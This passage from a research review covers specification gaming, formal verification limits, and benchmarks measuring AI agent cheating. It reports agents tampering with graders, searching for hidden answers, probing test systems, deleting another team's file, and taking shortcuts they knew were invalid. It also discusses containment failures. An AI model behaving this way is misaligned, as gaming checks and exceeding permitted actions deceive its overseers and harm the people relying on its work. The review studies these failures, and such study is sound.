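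In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers would then have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) is extremely sceptical that verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules, and that even with such rules, collecting accurate enough data about the world would be very hard.

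These criticisms apply most strongly to the broadest guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues also list more limited goals, such as verified sensors, remote kill switches and software without certain kinds of bug, and think these could succeed even if the most ambitious ones fail. A proof about software relies on far fewer assumptions about physics than a proof that a household robot will never hurt anyone.

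They also propose monitoring the AI while it runs and switching it off when the world model's predictions fail. A self-driving car cannot just turn off its controller on the road, so it would need a trustworthy backup to bring it to a safe stop. Rohrs and colleagues had recommended much the same for adaptive controllers. A monitor on the cart would detect that the tyres slip only when the cart first braked hard, 74 cm from the wall. If the cart instead braked hard for a moment at low speed near the start, the monitor could detect the error while there was still room to stop.

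### Recent work

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a simplified, logical version of their world model as they learn, so that a program can check it and detect when reality departs from it. It cites earlier work that measured how much accuracy this simplification loses, and other work that used learned models to improve policies with safety guarantees. It presents the combination as a vision for future research.

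Work on safety filters is more advanced but deals with narrower problems. Mousavi and colleagues illustrate their method with an aircraft. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies how a filter can make a machine settle in the wrong place or circle endlessly while staying inside the safe region. Both start from known equations of motion. Better software for finding proofs would make the verifier's work easier, but an engineer would still have to measure how well the tyres grip the floor.

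## What these cases imply for more capable AI

A safety filter or a proof covers only the dangers that its physical model contains. Some AI safety researchers expect this to matter more as AI improves, because a more capable optimiser may find more physical options than its designers can list. Their argument has three premises:

- Most real settings offer more strategies than people can search, and known physics does not let people rule out the ones they have missed.
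- Designers can forbid only what they foresee.
- A stronger search covers more of the options that nobody has forbidden.

If all three hold, better optimisers will find more behaviour that their designers did not expect. This behaviour does harm only if it scores higher than the intended behaviour and also damages something the score leaves out.

### Rich domains and cognitive uncontainability

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or precisely predict what it can do. Within the game, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice still knows that it will not knock the board over.

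Whether people can contain an agent depends partly on how rich its domain is. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if people cannot find all the best strategies by searching and cannot easily prove from the known rules that an event is impossible. Noughts and crosses on paper is not rich, and anyone who knows the basic strategies can draw against a perfect player. Chess is richer, because nobody can search all its positions. A chess match in a real room is richer still, because a player could also bribe the opponent or move a piece while nobody is looking.

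The physical world is rich in this sense, but many of the failures in simulated physics did not depend on that richness. The braking cart only has to choose when to accelerate and brake, and its designer could have foreseen the crash by asking whether the tyres might slip. Such cases show that people overlook problems they could have foreseen, but they don't show that some problems are impossible to foresee.

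Yudkowsky also describes a strong form of uncontainability, in which the agent uses facts that people don't know. Someone in the 11th century would understand cooling a house with river water, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. Most simulator exploits don't come close to this. Engineers understood the overlapping carbon atoms and the surfing on boxes once they saw them. Thompson's tone detector comes closer, since no one has explained how it measures time, but the search that produced it used no knowledge of electronics. Yudkowsky points out that a program less competent than a person can still be unpredictable if it searches where people find it hard to look, and he thinks this is true of most of the anecdotes.

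### What designers can forbid without foreseeing it

Designers can exclude some plans they have never thought of, because physical laws and weak hardware limit every plan. Suppose a warehouse robot weighs 50 kg and its battery stores 1.8 million joules. Conservation of energy prevents the battery from lifting the robot more than about 3.7 km, whatever policy the robot learns. But this limit is far too loose to keep people safe. A 5 kg parcel the robot pushes off a 2-metre shelf lands with 98 joules, enough to injure someone below, and the push uses almost none of the battery's energy.

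Tighter limits on hardware help more. If the robot's arm cannot reach the shelf, every plan to push parcels off it fails, including ones no one has imagined. But designers usually want the robot to reach the shelf, and each ability that makes it useful also adds ways for it to do damage. The premise that designers can forbid only what they foresee is therefore too strong, but it becomes more accurate as they give a system more abilities.

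### Whether a stronger search finds more exploits

Suppose one candidate design in a million exploits a fault in a simulator, and a search draws its candidates at random. The search has a 1 per cent chance of finding the exploit with 10,000 candidates, a 63 per cent chance with a million, and an over 99.99 per cent chance with ten million. A designer who checks the simulator with the small search will probably find nothing wrong. Krakovna and colleagues similarly note that in reinforcement learning, a very good algorithm might find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss.

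Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon of the video game NetHack. Along the way, the agent was rewarded for what a language model judged to be progress. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time, but often without leaving the first level. There it killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so that monsters kept changing their appearance. When one looked like the Oracle, the program that checked for success accepted it. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The researchers suspected, but did not prove, that the language model's guidance had made the search strong enough to reach rarer parts of the game.

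More capability can also make an agent give up an exploit. In Minecraft, an agent could use a glitch to make a tool appear in its inventory without crafting it. The agent earned the reward for the tool but could not use the tool to make better ones. An agent pretrained on the opening minutes of human play did not get stuck relying on the glitch. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent can reliably earn the larger rewards that come later, the glitch is no longer worth using.

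This works only when the intended behaviour scores higher than the exploit. The braking cart would not learn to stop safely from a longer search, because hitting the wall is the fastest plan in its model.

### Selected anecdotes and complete records

The best-known cases are selected anecdotes. One is enough to disprove the claim that a simulator has no exploits, but predicting a future system's behaviour requires knowing how often agents exploit their simulators, which anecdotes cannot show. Exploits that nobody noticed may also be missing from the record.

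Benchmarks that record every attempt avoid this problem. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 AI models eight attempts at each of 26 long engineering tasks, including the design of an electric aircraft and of concrete buildings. Language models read the records of all 2,912 attempts, and people checked each suspected exploit by hand. In 38 attempts, or 1.3 per cent, they found that the model had tried to score without doing the intended work. Models tampered with grading tools, looked for hidden answers or returned stored example parts instead of reconstructing new ones from drawings. Cole and colleagues describe no case in which a model exploited an error in simulated physics.

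The aircraft task gave the models little chance to do so. A model received a parts catalogue, the autopilot's code and a few practice flights, and had to write its own physics calculations. It could not run the simulator that later tested its aircraft in 34 hidden conditions, so it could not find the simulator's faults by trial and error. The hidden simulator may therefore explain the low rate as much as the models' restraint does.

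Honest designs also depended too much on the cases the models had been given. The models' work scored an average of 18 points higher on those cases than on hidden ones, on a scale where 0 is the starting design and 100 is an estimate of the best achievable. In physical engineering, the gap was 13 points. Cole and colleagues also asked the models to predict their hidden scores, and the models overestimated them by 21 points on average. In half of the attempts, the model had named a risk that its work would not generalise, but its predictions were just as inflated in those attempts as in the others.

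### When failure on hardware comes too late

Most simulator exploits stop working on a real machine, so engineers soon discover them and lose little more than training time. But that failure can cause an accident in the first real test, as it does with the braking cart.

Behaviour that works on the real machine is harder to catch, because nobody has a reason to look for a fault when it succeeds. Dharna and colleagues recount an example from the tokamak project by DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, in which an early controller held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It used magnetic coils that served another purpose, and this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy, but asked the team not to use it again in case it broke something. The team removed the controller's access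 to those coils and retrained it.

This happened without any simulator error. The physicists knew not to use the coils that way, but nobody had built that constraint into the controller. They noticed the strain before anything broke, partly because they understood the machine well. If the machine had been less familiar, or the damage had built up slowly, they might have kept the controller after a successful test.

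### Models that know physics

Current language models, unlike evolutionary algorithms, can recognise that a solar panel floating in mid-air is absurd. A language model still produced designs with floating tiers in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. In the simulator, these structures were about four times as efficient as a flat panel.

A separate coding agent, working with a human expert, identified the fault. It wrote a check that starts from the panels touching the ground, follows shared corners to other panels and penalises any structure with panels it cannot reach. The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator did not register some of these as solid, so light passed through them and they cast no shadows. After another correction, the best design with the same panel area as an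 open cube from 2012 collected 2.9 per cent more energy than the cube.

Part of the explanation may be that the search keeps whatever scores best. If 99 of every 100 designs a model writes obey gravity, the chance of at least one floating structure in 200 independent designs is 87 per cent. If floating raises the score, the search will build on that design. The model's knowledge makes absurd proposals rarer, but the search still selects among proposals by score. The project does not report how often the model proposed impossible structures.

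A model also needs to see the resulting behaviour to detect a problem with it. Li and colleagues describe tests in which language models wrote rewards for simulated humanoids, and GPT-4.1 rated how well the trained behaviour matched the instructions. A version of Eureka that received only numerical feedback scored 0.47. A newer system that also analysed the robot's movements visually scored 0.70, though other differences between the two systems may have contributed.

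### Whether models act on what they know

A model that recognises a shortcut as invalid may still take it. The best current evidence for this comes from tests of how often AI agents cheat. Most of these tests involve software, cybersecurity or data analysis, so they don't measure how often a model would exploit a physics engine or damage a robot.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures cheating on ordinary tasks, in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

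Models sometimes cheat even when they understand the rules. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. Asking them to produce valid work lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points. A stricter prompt worked better in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on cybersecurity exercises. Listing forbidden actions and warning of automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own systems.

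| Test | Tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Ordinary agent tasks | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| *BAITBENCH* | Machine learning with planted shortcuts | 57.1% |
| Kouremetis | Cybersecurity exercises | 33.0%, or 8.5% with the strictest prompt |
| Cole and colleagues | Software, science and engineering | 1.3% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the tests define cheating differently and some make it much easier. *BAITBENCH* put a shortcut in every task, whereas Cole and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts beforehand by telling agents to look for them.

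Cheating does not seem to rise steadily with capability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not try consistently more or less often, which AISI attributes largely to differences in training. In some cases a model wrote in its reasoning that an action might be cheating and then took it anyway. In Cole and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked eighth of 14, had the highest rate of attempted exploits, at 5.3 per cent.

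A capable optimiser's ability to find an exploit is therefore distinct from its tendency to use it. The ability probably grows as systems become more capable, while the tendency depends heavily on training and can fall. Even a low rate of cheating can matter when people use a system often. If an agent cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and a company ran it 1,000 times a day, it would cheat about eight times a day. AISI also warns that more capable models might cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, even if they cheat no more often.

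### Containment and unknown physical effects

Containment means keeping an AI system from affecting anything outside its permitted surroundings. A designer who relies on it has to assume that they have listed every way the system could affect things outside. The evolved radio used a source of interference that Layzell had not considered, which is a reason to doubt that any such list is complete. A cautious designer would therefore record every point where safety depends on the system having few options, and add safeguards that do not all rest on the same assumption.

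How these circuits evolved also suggests a limit on what a capable system could do. Thompson's search needed a very large number of tests on a real chip to find effects that nobody had specified. A system that cannot run such tests has to predict unfamiliar effects from theory. A more capable model could predict more of them and would need fewer tests, but it would still need facts about the particular device, such as how strongly neighbouring wires disturb each other.
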